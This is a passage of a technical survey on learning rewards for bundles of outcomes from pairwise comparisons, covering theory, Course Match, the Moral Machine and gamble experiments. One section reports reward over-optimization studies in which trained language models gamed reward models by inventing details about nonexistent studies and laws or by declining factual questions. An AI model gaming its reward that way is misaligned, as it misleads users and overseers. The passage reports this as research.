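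Their simplest example closely resembles the ten-part machine. Written as a reward over bundles of up to 100 outcomes, it is 0.5 for the empty bundle and falls by 0.005 for each outcome added, but rises by 0.55 if the bundle contains all ten special outcomes. The bundle of only those ten has the maximum reward, 1.

In general, √n of the n outcomes are special, so with 10,000 outcomes, only one random bundle in 2^100 contains all 100 special ones. A model that ignores the bonus therefore predicts almost every random bundle correctly. The data don't reveal which outcomes are special, so the learner can do little better than choose the empty bundle.

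Balkanski and Singer use masking outcomes to extend the result to random bundles from any distribution. When costs lie between 0 and 1, no learner with a sample of size polynomial in n can guarantee a bundle whose cost exceeds the minimum by less than 1/2 − o(1), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Tossing a coin to choose between the empty bundle and the full one comes within 1/2 of the minimum on average, without any data. A sample large enough to predict costs with a small average error therefore barely improves the guarantee on the learner's choice.

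### Accuracy along the path of a search

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* that, for a search to succeed, the learned reward only has to be accurate for the bundles the search evaluates. When the greedy method picks k of n outcomes, it evaluates at most about kn of the 2^n bundles.

Errors on those bundles still matter. Suppose the reward is submodular and adding an outcome never lowers it. If the greedy method picks ten outcomes using the true reward, it is guaranteed at least 65% of the best possible value. If the learned reward can be off by up to 1% on each bundle the method evaluates, the guarantee falls to 59%, and with errors of up to 10% it falls to 30%. Errors accumulate with each pick, so when the method picks 100 outcomes, errors of up to 1% lower the guarantee to 31%.

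A learner with fixed data can't check this condition because it has no access to the true rewards of the bundles the search will reach. The search also favors bundles whose learned reward exceeds their true reward. For the coverage rewards above, no learner can reach the accuracy that a good guarantee would need.

Qian and colleagues build artificial search paths from existing data and train a model on them. This practical method had the best average rank of 25 methods on five standard design tasks, but they call its link to their theorems "motivational rather than a formal implication".

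Rosenfeld and others studied an easier task, in which the learner chooses from a random selection of bundles instead of from all of them. They found that learners can do this well for exactly those classes of rewards whose values they can predict well. Good predictions are therefore enough for good choices if the options come from the same source as the data.

### Caution and coverage with human comparisons

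Zhu and colleagues show that the same problem arises with human comparisons, using an example with four options. The options correspond to the four bundles of two outcomes, A and B, where A is worth −1, B is worth 0.1 and there is no interaction between them. The best choice is B alone. The data consist of many comparisons of {A, B} with {A} and one comparison of {A} with the empty bundle.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person prefers {A} in that single comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the maximum-likelihood fit gives A a positive value. A learner that chooses the bundle with the highest estimated reward will then usually include A and lose at least 1. More comparisons of {A, B} with {A} improve only the estimate of B, so the average loss stays above 0.1 however many of them there are.

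A pessimistic learner considers every reward that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one, and scores each bundle by the lowest value any of these rewards gives it. This lowers the scores of both bundles that contain A, because A's value depends on one answer. In the example, this learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimates became more accurate for the pairs in the data, but the choices based on them did not improve.

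If the reward is additive, comparing {A, B} with {A} measures B's value, so the data cover B alone even though no comparison includes it. If A and B may interact, the same comparison measures B's value plus the interaction between them. The answers then fit a B worth 0.1 with no interaction just as well as a B worth −1 with an interaction of 1.1. Whether the data cover a bundle therefore depends on the hypothesis class as well as the comparisons.

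Zhu and colleagues' guarantee multiplies the estimation error by a factor that is larger when the data cover the best bundle poorly. Coverage is poor if the best bundle depends on a feature that rarely differs between the bundles compared, and there is no guarantee if that feature never differs. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their guarantee by more than a constant factor.

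The guarantee also holds relative to any other bundle, so a pessimistic choice is nearly as good as the best bundle that the data cover well. That bundle may be far from the best overall, because pessimism protects a learner from combinations it might overrate but doesn't help it find those it underrates. In the A, B, C example, where the learner can have two outcomes, suppose no comparison includes A and B together. A pessimistic learner that allows for interactions has to assume that A and B might clash, so it chooses C with A or B for a reward of 4, although A with B would give 10.

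### Optimizing hard against a learned reward

When developers train a language model against a learned reward, they usually penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Zhu and colleagues see this penalty as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the model close to responses that the data cover. Without enough restraint, the learned reward can keep rising while the quality of the responses stalls or falls, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people.

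*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an exact example with a few possible outputs. As optimization strengthens, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. In a second version, the learned reward overrates an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start.

Gold scores have both fallen and plateaued during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment that used scoring checklists to reward answers to medical questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the score used for training rose to 72%.

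In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models fitted to comparisons. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in learned reward was not matched by a gain in the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off but hardly fell. They attribute the plateau to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

More comparisons narrowed the gap. When they picked the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000.

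Some of the unsupported gain came from formatting and length. The language models also learned to exploit the reward models' inability to check facts. Language models trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in their answers to 97–100% of test questions, up from 83–95% before training. Those trained against another left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21%.

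Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theory, every response has an independent reward, so a learner knows nothing about responses it hasn't seen compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the expected reward of the best of these grows only as √log M. If every response could answer every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise their upper bound by only 37%. The distance a model can usefully move from its starting point grows only with log M.

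They tested this by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons answered by a larger model, then picking the best-scoring of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold reward they reached followed √log M closely, although log M fitted almost as well.

None of these experiments isolates missed interactions as the cause of over-optimization. Missed interactions cannot arise in Aouad and colleagues' theory, because rewards are independent and a learner can infer nothing about a combination from its parts. Wang, Du and colleagues removed features such as formatting and disclaimers one at a time and all together, but did not test whether the reward model misjudged particular combinations. One could test this directly by scoring responses with neither of two features, each feature alone, and both, then comparing the interaction in the learned reward with the one in the gold reward.

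### Asking about the bundles the model favours

The impossibility results assume that the learner can't choose new comparisons based on earlier answers. The proofs no longer apply if it can request comparisons involving the bundles its model currently scores highest.

For coverage rewards, the greedy method needs only comparisons, because each step adds whichever outcome makes the best bundle. Picking ten of 100 outcomes takes at most 945 error-free comparisons and guarantees at least 65% of the best possible value. In the example with ten groups, the greedy method soon has two outcomes from each group. A third outcome then adds 1 if it comes from the good group and only 0.5 if it comes from a bad one, so the next comparisons identify the good group.

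In Balkanski and Singer's hardest example, two rounds of comparisons are enough to find the best bundle if people report ties. A masking outcome on its own is worth much less than any other single outcome, so the learner can identify the masking outcomes by comparing every other outcome with one fixed outcome. It then bundles all the remaining outcomes and asks whether removing each one would make that bundle better or worse. The outcomes whose removal makes it worse form the best bundle. This takes about 1.5n comparisons, but the learner can't plan the second round until it has the answers to the first.

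Some evidence suggests that fresh answers help in language-model training. Wang, Du and colleagues cite work by Wolf and others in which repeated rounds of training on new comparisons reduced over-optimization, though the gains diminished. In their own experiment, they replaced the learned reward with the gold reward for a random 5% of responses during training. Judges preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 68.0% of the time, compared with 66.6% without this replacement. Checking 20% of responses and penalizing those that the learned reward overrated raised the figure to 71.4%. Both methods corrected the training signal without retraining the reward model.

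Comparing only the bundles the model ranks highest can still miss a valuable combination. In the A, B, C example, an additive learner ranks C with A and C with B highest, and comparing those two doesn't test A with B. The learner also needs comparisons that include combinations its data cover poorly, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. Even then, if ten outcomes were valuable together only when the bundle contained nothing else, comparisons among other bundles would not show which ten they were.

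## Experiments with people

The proofs give the number of comparisons needed under each restriction on the reward, but only experiments can show how closely people's preferences fit a restriction. In some experiments, people directly report interactions between outcomes. In others, researchers fit a simple model and a flexible one to the same choices and check which predicts new choices better.

### Reporting interactions in Course Match

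Business schools such as Wharton assign places on popular courses with a system called Course Match. Each student gives every course a value from 0 to 100 and can add an adjustment, from −200 to 200, for any pair. A schedule is worth the sum of its courses' values plus the adjustments for the pairs it contains, so the system allows interactions up to order 2. With 25 courses, a full report consists of 25 values and 300 adjustments. By the formula used earlier, learning such a reward to within 5% error with 99% confidence would take about 6,600 random comparisons, up to a constant factor.

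Before Wharton adopted Course Match, Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested it in a laboratory with 132 of the school's MBA students and published the results in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (2022). The students reported their preferences over 25 courses and later chose between pairs of schedules, so the researchers could check the reports against those choices. On average, students were happier with Course Match than with the auction the school had been using, and found it fairer.

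Students hardly used the adjustments, however. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) report that the average student made 1.08 of the 300 possible adjustments. The median was 0, so at least half of the students made none. Students also gave values to only about half of the courses, or about twelve. Twelve courses form 66 pairs, so even among the courses they valued, the average student adjusted fewer than 2% of the pairs.

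The reports were also inaccurate. In about 16% of the comparisons, students preferred the schedule that their own report valued less, and the median difference in value in these cases was 13%. (Soumalias and colleagues describe the 16% as a share of students, but it is a share of comparisons.)

The adjustments may be missing because the students' preferences were nearly additive, in which case a learner needs to find only 25 numbers. Or the students' preferences may include interactions that they can't think of when they face a list of 300 pairs. Soumalias and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and developed an extension of Course Match that uses comparisons to correct students' reports.

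Contradictions between students' reports and their choices don't show on their own whether a student left out an interaction or misjudged the value of a single course. Suppose a student values accounting at 70, valuation at 65 and negotiation at 50, but accounting and valuation overlap, so together they are worth 40 less than their sum. If the student doesn't report this adjustment, the reported values add up to 135 for accounting with valuation and 120 for accounting with negotiation. The first pair is actually worth 95, so the student will choose the second. But a student with no interactions who had overrated valuation by 20 in the report would make the same choice.

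We can distinguish the two with another comparison that replaces accounting with an unrelated course in both schedules. The student whose preferences include the interaction switches to valuation, while the student who overrated valuation still prefers negotiation. Budish and Kessler chose their comparisons to test whether students received good and fair schedules, so they did not isolate single pairs of courses in this way.

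Course schedules may also contain fewer interactions than other bundles. The timetable prevents students from taking two courses at the same hour, so they never need to report these conflicts. The students in the laboratory were not going to take the courses they received, so they had less reason to work through every pair.

### Interactions in conjoint surveys

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to measure interactions without asking people to name them. People rate or choose between products that differ in several attributes at once, such as a phone's price, screen and battery. Statisticians then estimate how much each attribute contributes on average, called its main effect, and how much the combinations add. Some versions adapt to the respondent. Soumalias and colleagues describe one that first roughly ranks the attributes by importance and then asks for comparisons. They consider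 such methods suitable for about five to ten attributes.

A common rule of thumb comes from *Stated Choice Methods* (2000), a textbook by Jordan Louviere, David Hensher and Joffre Swait. Under this rule, main effects account for 70–90% of the explained variance in people's responses, interactions between pairs account for 5–15%, and higher-order interactions account for the rest. The rule is a generalization about the field, not the result of a particular experiment, so it is at best a rough guide to any new set of outcomes.

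Even if the figures are right, interactions may still matter for choosing a bundle, because a main effect is the average difference an outcome makes across all bundles and so includes part of any interaction. In the A, B, C example, A is worth 1 alone and 9 when B is present, so its main effect is 5. The table shows how the variance divides when every bundle is equally likely, for that example, the ten-part machine, and a pair of outcomes that are worth something only together.

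| Reward | Main effects | Pairs | Higher orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two outcomes, worthless apart | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| A, B and C | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Ten-part machine among 20 outcomes | 86% | 1% | 13% |

Main effects account for 70–90% of the variance in both earlier examples, but an additive reward leads to a poor choice in each. In the machine example, a researcher who tested only pairs would find almost nothing. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan explained in 1974 why additive models tend to predict well. If more of each attribute is always better, a weighted sum usually follows the true relationship closely, even when the attributes interact.

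A survey's design can also hide interactions completely. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 possible products, so researchers often show people just enough of them to estimate the main effects. With three attributes, four products are enough: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. In our example, these are worth 1, 1, 3 and 13. An additive model fits these values perfectly, with 5 for A, 5 for B, 7 for C and −4 for a product with none of them.

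The fit is perfect because C is present in exactly the products where A and B are both present or both absent. C's own effect therefore can't be separated from the interaction of A and B, and the model overestimates C's value by 4. It assigns 6 to A with B, when the true value is 10, and 8 to either of them with C, when the true value is 4. More respondents would not help. The survey would need at least one product that breaks this pattern, such as A with B.

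### Judgments from the Moral Machine

A much larger test of additive rewards comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each decision is a comparison between two bundles, which are groups of characters drawn from 20 types, including a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a dog.

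Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, analysed the 15,226,477 decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their simplest reward for a group adds up one number for each character in it. Another depends only on whether the car would have to swerve to save the group and whether the group is crossing illegally. A third adds these two rewards together and has 22 numbers in all. They fitted all three with the Bradley-Terry model and compared them with a neural network that had more than 3,000 weights and no restrictions on how the characters' effects could interact. They tested every model on dilemmas that were not in its training data.

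| Model | Decisions predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Sum over characters | 71.9% |
| Sum over characters, swerving and crossing | 75.6% |
| The same, with selected pairs and triples | 75.8% |
| The same, with six types of dilemma | 76.0% |
| Final model, after three more rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The model with 22 numbers and no interactions achieves about 96% of the neural network's improvement over guessing. No model could do much better than the network, because people disagree with one another. Predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, and even this overestimates the achievable accuracy, because it uses the same answers to determine the majority and to test the prediction.

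The flexible model also needs a lot of data before it predicts better than the simple ones. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, an earlier analysis of about 12.5 million of the decisions, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) trained both kinds of model on samples of different sizes. The simple models predicted better when trained on as many decisions as a large laboratory experiment would collect. The neural network overtook them at around 100,000 decisions.

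Two models can have similar average accuracy even if one makes large errors about particular choices. In the earlier analysis, the additive model with swerving and crossing predicted that 41% of people would save a pregnant woman crossing illegally instead of a cat crossing legally, when in fact 78% did. The model had learned penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally that fitted most dilemmas, but here they added up to more than the difference in value between a person and a cat.

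Even with 15 million decisions, it was difficult to find out what the simple model lacked. Among so many dilemmas, the largest differences between its predictions and people's answers are often flukes. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model's predictions with the neural network's, which average out much of this noise. They grouped the dilemmas where the two models disagreed, looked for a common feature, added it to the simple model and repeated the process.

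The first features they added were six types of dilemma, such as people against animals or old against young. They describe these as at least as complex as 20-way interactions, because recognizing such a dilemma means checking for every type of character. For comparison, they also started with all pairs and triples of the original features and repeatedly removed those that made no clear difference. This reduced 1,562 features to 181, but the resulting model was less accurate than the one with the six types of dilemma, because the limit to pairs and triples had excluded the features that mattered most.

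However, a dilemma's type depends on both groups, not on a single bundle, so no reward function over bundles can represent its effect exactly, even with terms of every order. Suppose people get a bonus when the alternative is a group of animals, but neither people nor animals get one against a mixed group. If each group had a single reward, the log odds around the cycle of three comparisons (people against animals, animals against the mixed group, and the mixed group against people) would add up to zero, as in Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes. The bonus changes only the first of these, so the sum is no longer zero. Part of the neural network's advantage therefore comes from dropping the assumption that each bundle has one fixed reward.

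The data also show an interaction within a single group. When the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% of people saved the boy instead of an old man. When each side also included a man, the share fell to 52%. Under an additive reward, the two men would cancel out and the percentages would match. When the old man was crossing illegally instead, 88% saved the boy with or without the extra men.

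Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people do not hold children responsible for crossing illegally but do hold a group responsible if it includes an adult. Representing this takes a third-order interaction. A negative term for a man who crosses illegally would explain the fall from 64% to 52%. But that term would also lower the value of the old man's group when it crosses illegally, which would raise the 88%. To keep the 88% constant, the model needs another term that cancels the penalty when the group already includes an old man. Each of these terms has a magnitude of about 0.5 on the log-odds scale.

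The evidence that this effect replicates is weaker than it first appears. In a preregistered experiment, three of the four differences that Agrawal and colleagues predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons that they expected to show no difference showed none. But their test counted a difference in either direction. In the supplementary table, people saved the children who were crossing illegally more often when an adult was with them, the opposite of the original result. Either the table's column headings are swapped or the effect reversed.

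Each visitor to the Moral Machine saw 13 dilemmas, too few to estimate even the additive model's 22 numbers for one person, so the reward is fitted to pooled answers and describes a population. Differences between people can then look like interactions between outcomes, as with Gentzkow's newspaper readers. The visitors also always chose between two groups of victims and faced no consequences. People might combine outcomes differently if they had to live with the results.

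### Choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles for money, each with several possible payoffs and a probability for each payoff. They used 9,831 different pairs, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) reports that the full collection has 242,879 judgments on 13,006 pairs, or about 19 per pair.

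Peterson and colleagues arranged theories of choice in order of flexibility and used neural networks to find the best version of each:

- Expected utility: the value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs' utilities, each multiplied by its probability.
- Prospect theory: the same sum, but people may also treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.
- Value-based: each gamble has a value of its own, which can depend on its payoffs and probabilities in any way.
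- Context-dependent: the other gamble can also affect how people see this one.

Expected utility and prospect theory are additive across payoffs. The value-based class allows interactions within a gamble, much as a reward model with interaction terms allows them within a bundle. The context-dependent class has no equivalent among reward models, which give a bundle the same score whatever it is compared with.

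Each step up the list improved predictions on about 1,000 pairs that the models had not seen. Expected utility predicted the majority's choice for 81.4% of pairs, prospect theory for 82.3%, and the context-dependent network for 84.8%. Peterson and colleagues mainly measured how close the predicted percentages were to the real ones. By this measure, allowing interactions within a gamble helped more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory, and allowing one gamble to affect the other helped most.

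As in the Moral Machine study, the best model did not give each option a fixed value. A follow-up analysis found the same pattern. Predictions improved only slightly when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but much more when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles.

The amount of data needed to justify a more flexible model depended on which parts of the model were learned. For expected utility, a learned utility curve outperformed every formula proposed by researchers once it had about a quarter of the data. That is roughly 2,500 pairs, or about 47,000 judgments if each pair had 19. For prospect theory, the learned curves needed about a fifth of the data. The less restricted models needed more data but eventually did better.

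The ranking of two established theories also depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory that applies probability weights to payoffs in order of size, beat the original on datasets the size of those in earlier experiments, but the original did slightly better on the full dataset. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychologists' theories may have stayed simple because their experiments were too small to support more complex ones.

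A public contest shows how limited flexible models are when trained on such small datasets. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes the contest, which gave entrants 210 pairs of gambles for training and tested their models on 60 more. Of the 20 entries, the only one that used no theory of human behaviour came 16th. It predicted a new person's choices about as well as the average choices of 15 other people did. The winner, which combined machine learning with psychological theory, did as well as the average of 24 people. The runner-up used no machine learning and did as well as the average of 23.

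Theory still helped when data were plentiful. Peterson and colleagues built a model that combines two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, with the mix depending on both gambles. It predicted new choices about as well as the unrestricted network, getting the majority choice right 84.2% of the time, and it needed less data. When a richer model becomes worthwhile therefore depends both on people's preferences and on how well the model's designers have guessed the form of the interactions.

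Some of the complexity may come from careless answers. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of gambles in which one was plainly better. Choices between such gambles were consistently closer to 50–50 in Peterson and colleagues' data than in other datasets. Thomas and colleagues attribute this to noisier decisions in the online experiment.

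These pairs matter because Peterson and colleagues found some of the largest gaps between the simple and flexible models on them. Their combined model gives these pairs a separate, fixed probability. A flexible model can learn when people are likely to answer carelessly, which improves its predictions without revealing anything about what people value. Xing describes this problem of uneven attention.

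Gambles also differ from bundles because a gamble pays only one of its possible payoffs, so the payoffs can't be complements in the way that a left and a right shoe are. The interactions in this study concern how people judge a set of possibilities. The stakes were also small, with participants earning $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one randomly chosen problem.

### Comparing a robot's movements

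Robotics researchers often learn rewards from comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two movements they prefer than to demonstrate a good one. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), Erdem Bıyık, Nicolas Huynh, Mykel Kochenderfer and Dorsa Sadigh instead modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, which assumes little more than that similar movements have similar rewards. They chose each question to be as informative as possible.

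In a user study, people compared shots by a robot arm playing a version of mini-golf. The flexible reward predicted their preferences better than a linear one. We would expect this if the best shot has a moderate speed, because a linear reward always rates either the fastest or the slowest shot highest, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

But a reward can be non-linear without any interactions. Someone might like medium speeds, whatever the angle, and medium angles, whatever the speed. A sum of two curves would describe these preferences exactly. A reward over bundles of yes-or-no outcomes can differ from a weighted sum only through interactions, because each outcome has just two levels. The Gaussian process's advantage over a linear reward in mini-golf may therefore not apply to bundles. To measure the interactions separately, researchers could fit a third reward that adds a curve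 for speed to a curve for angle, and check how much better the Gaussian process predicts than this third reward.

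## Trials on simulated respondents

Experiments with people can show how well a reward model predicts choices, but rarely how good the bundle it picks is, because nobody knows the person's true reward. A simulated respondent is a program that computes the true reward of any bundle, so researchers can score the model's final choice as well as its predictions. They have tested several practical methods for bundles this way.

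### Networks in which more is never worse

An ordinary neural network can represent any reward, including one that falls when an outcome is added. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, rule this out with constraints on the network's parts. The network's input is a 1 for each outcome in the bundle and a 0 for each of the others. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies the function

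φ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)),

which is 0 for negative z, rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. The reward is a weighted sum of the last neurons' outputs.

The weights must be non-negative and the biases non-positive. Since φ never falls as z rises, non-negative weights mean that adding an outcome can't lower any neuron's output, so it can't lower the reward. Non-positive biases make every neuron output 0 when the bundle is empty, so the empty bundle is worth 0.

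The two flat parts of φ allow interactions. Write A for 1 if the bundle contains A and 0 if not, and likewise for B and C. Then φ(A + B) is 1 for either outcome and still 1 for both, so a neuron of this kind makes them substitutes. φ(A + B − 1) is 1 only for both, which makes them complements. The earlier A, B, C example is

A + B + 3C + 8φ(A + B − 1).

The ten-part machine also needs only one extra neuron, 30φ(number of parts − 9), although no model that limits interactions to nine outcomes can represent it. Many networks use the activation function max(0, z), which has no upper limit. Under the same constraints, these networks could represent complements but not substitutes.

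Weissteiner and colleagues prove that their network needs only two layers of neurons to represent any reward function that gives the empty bundle 0 and never decreases when outcomes are added. Each neuron in the first layer detects whether the bundle contains a particular group of outcomes. Each neuron in the second layer corresponds to a level of reward and switches on if the bundle contains any group worth at least that much. The output adds up the steps between levels whose neurons are on. For 20 outcomes, this takes up to 1,048,575 neurons per layer, but matching q answers takes at most q per layer.

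The constraints therefore allow interactions of any sign, size and order, except substitution so strong that adding an outcome makes a bundle worse. The resulting class of rewards is almost as broad as it would be without constraints, so a network can learn from 100 answers only if its training favours rewards like the respondents' own.

The tests used simulated bidders for radio licences. The networks learned from the bidders' values for 10 to 300 bundles, not from comparisons, and then ordered new bundles. The monotone network ordered them better than an ordinary one in 31 of 33 tests. With 50 values from a national bidder for 29 licences, it put about 96% of pairs in the right order, compared with 90% for the ordinary network. With ten values from a local bidder for 98 licences, the monotone network got 63% right and the ordinary one 60%, rising to 89% and 77% with 100 values.

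Weissteiner and colleagues then ran whole auctions with 100 value queries per bidder. The first 40 queries used random bundles. After that, the program repeatedly fitted a network to each bidder's answers, found the division of licences with the highest predicted total value, and asked each bidder about the bundle they would get under it. Because φ consists of straight pieces, standard optimization software can search for that division without listing every bundle. The table gives the percentage of the best possible total value that each method lost.

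| Licences in the auction | Monotone network | Ordinary network | Sparse Fourier model | Random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 (interactions only in pairs) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 30.3 |
| 18 (neighbouring licences are complements) | 0.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 31.7 |
| 29 (modelled on a UK auction) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 28.6 |
| 98 (modelled on a Canadian auction) | 8.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 | 48.8 |

The choice of questions mattered far more than the choice of network. The auctions also went well without accurate models of every bidder. In the prediction tests for the second auction, a monotone network trained on 100 of the national bidder's values explained only 68% of the variation in that bidder's other values, but the auction still lost less than 1% of the possible total.

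### Ten comparisons in Course Match

Unlike bidders, who can name prices, students choosing courses have no natural unit of value, so Soumalias and colleagues built their extension of Course Match around comparisons. Students first fill in the usual form, with values for courses and adjustments for pairs of courses. The program trains a monotone-value network for each student on the schedule values that the form implies, with strong regularization so that the network doesn't copy every mistake in the form. It then adjusts the network to fit the student's comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula and much weaker regularization, on the view that people answer comparisons more reliably than they report values.

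Online binary insertion sort chooses the questions. The program keeps a list of schedules in the student's order of preference and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate course prices, which determine the schedules the student could afford.
2. Take the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that isn't yet on the list.
3. Ask the student to compare it with the schedule in the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, until its place is clear.
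4. Retrain the network on every ordering that the longer list implies, and return to the second step.

Placing a new schedule in a ranked list of seven takes three answers and settles seven pairs. Ordering ten schedules takes at most 25 answers and settles all 45 pairs. If the program instead compared each new schedule only with the best one so far, 25 answers might settle only 25 pairs.

Soumalias and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a student who can take two courses but can't afford courses 1 and 2 together. Rewards are additive in this example, and the form contains an error for every course.

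| Values | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair by these values | True value of that pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
| Reported | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| After one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| After two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The first question compares courses 1 and 4 with courses 2 and 4, and the second compares courses 1 and 3 with courses 1 and 4. Two answers are enough to find the best pair, although three of the four values are still wrong.

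The main simulations had 100 students, who each wanted up to five of 25 courses. Across several levels of competition for seats, ten comparisons per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the worst-off student's utility by 17–29%. The table shows one of these settings. All figures are percentages of the average utility that Course Match would achieve if it knew every student's true preferences.

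| Information about each student | Average student | Worst-off student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form only | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| Form and 10 random comparisons | 79.9 | 42.2 |
| Form and 10 comparisons with the best schedule so far | 86.7 | 46.3 |
| Form and 10 comparisons from insertion sort | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| Form and 20 random comparisons | 80.9 | 44.1 |
| Form and 20 comparisons from insertion sort | 90.2 | 55.1 |
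| Form without mistakes | 98.8 | 72.7 |
| True preferences | 100.0 | 73.1 |

Ten answers are far too few to learn a reward with pair terms. They guarantee an ordering of only five of the 53,130 possible five-course schedules. They still help because the form already supplies a rough reward, and because they concern the schedules the student is most likely to receive.

Even 20 answers to random questions barely improved the schedules. After five, the network correctly predicted more than 90% of a student's answers to further random questions, so those answers taught it little. With insertion sort, it correctly predicted only 50–60% of the answers, because it had to distinguish between schedules that it rated almost equally.

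### How realistic the students were

Soumalias and colleagues tuned the simulated students' mistakes so that their reports would resemble those in the laboratory study at Wharton. Each simulated student forgot to value half of the courses, starting with the least valuable, and left out nearly half of the remaining adjustments. The values they did report contained random errors. The resulting forms averaged about 12.5 valued courses and one adjustment, as in the laboratory. The forms agreed with 81–83% of the simulated students' choices, compared with 84% for the real students.

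The simulated students' true interactions came from a grid of courses. For each student, the program picked one or more favourite courses as centres. A centre and the courses directly beside, above and below it were substitutes, while a centre and its diagonal neighbours were complements. The laboratory data can't confirm this arrangement, because they contain students' reports and choices but not the interactions that students failed to report.

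The simulated interactions were also easy to express on the form. A form filled in without mistakes, though limited to adjustments for pairs, achieves 98.8% of the utility available with full information (bottom rows of the table). Nearly all the benefit of comparisons therefore comes from correcting mistakes, as Soumalias and colleagues point out, rather than from learning interactions the form can't express.

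They confirmed this by repeating the simulations with additive preferences, after adjusting the students' mistakes to match the laboratory figures for disagreements between reports and choices. Ten comparisons then raised average utility by 9.0% and the worst-off student's by 24.5%, compared with 10.5% and 25.8% in the original simulation. The method is useful whether or not courses interact, so its success isn't evidence that it can discover complements.

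Another favourable assumption is that students answer every comparison correctly. Insertion sort has students compare schedules of similar value, where mistakes are most likely, and it infers several orderings from each answer. If a student wrongly ranks a new schedule below the middle of a list of seven, the program also places it below the three schedules above the middle. One mistake can therefore produce four false orderings. In a later paper, some of the same researchers report that an error rate of 16% halves the method's benefit.

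### Descriptions in place of answers

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examine whether students need to answer comparisons at all. Each student fills in the form and writes one description of their preferences. A language model reads the description and answers about 300 comparisons on the student's behalf. These answers then correct a monotone-value network trained on the form, much as the student's own answers would.

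The main experiments used the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, with instructions to list the courses in each schedule, then the complements and substitutes among them, before choosing. These instructions raised its accuracy from 60% to 72%. Accuracy was similar, between 71% and 74%, when other combinations of models wrote the descriptions and answered the questions.

More than a quarter of the answers were therefore wrong, and the usual Bradley-Terry training handles wrong answers badly. Its penalty for an answer is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a few confident disagreements can dominate the training. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues replaced it with generalized cross-entropy,

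(1 − p^q) / q,

with q between 0 and 1. Their experiments used q = 0.3, which limits the penalty to 3.3. An answer to which the network gives a 1% chance then pulls on the network a quarter as strongly as under the usual penalty, while an answer with a 50% chance keeps about four-fifths of its pull. With 300 answers, the new penalty improved the value of students' schedules by 19.3%, compared with 8.3% for the old one.

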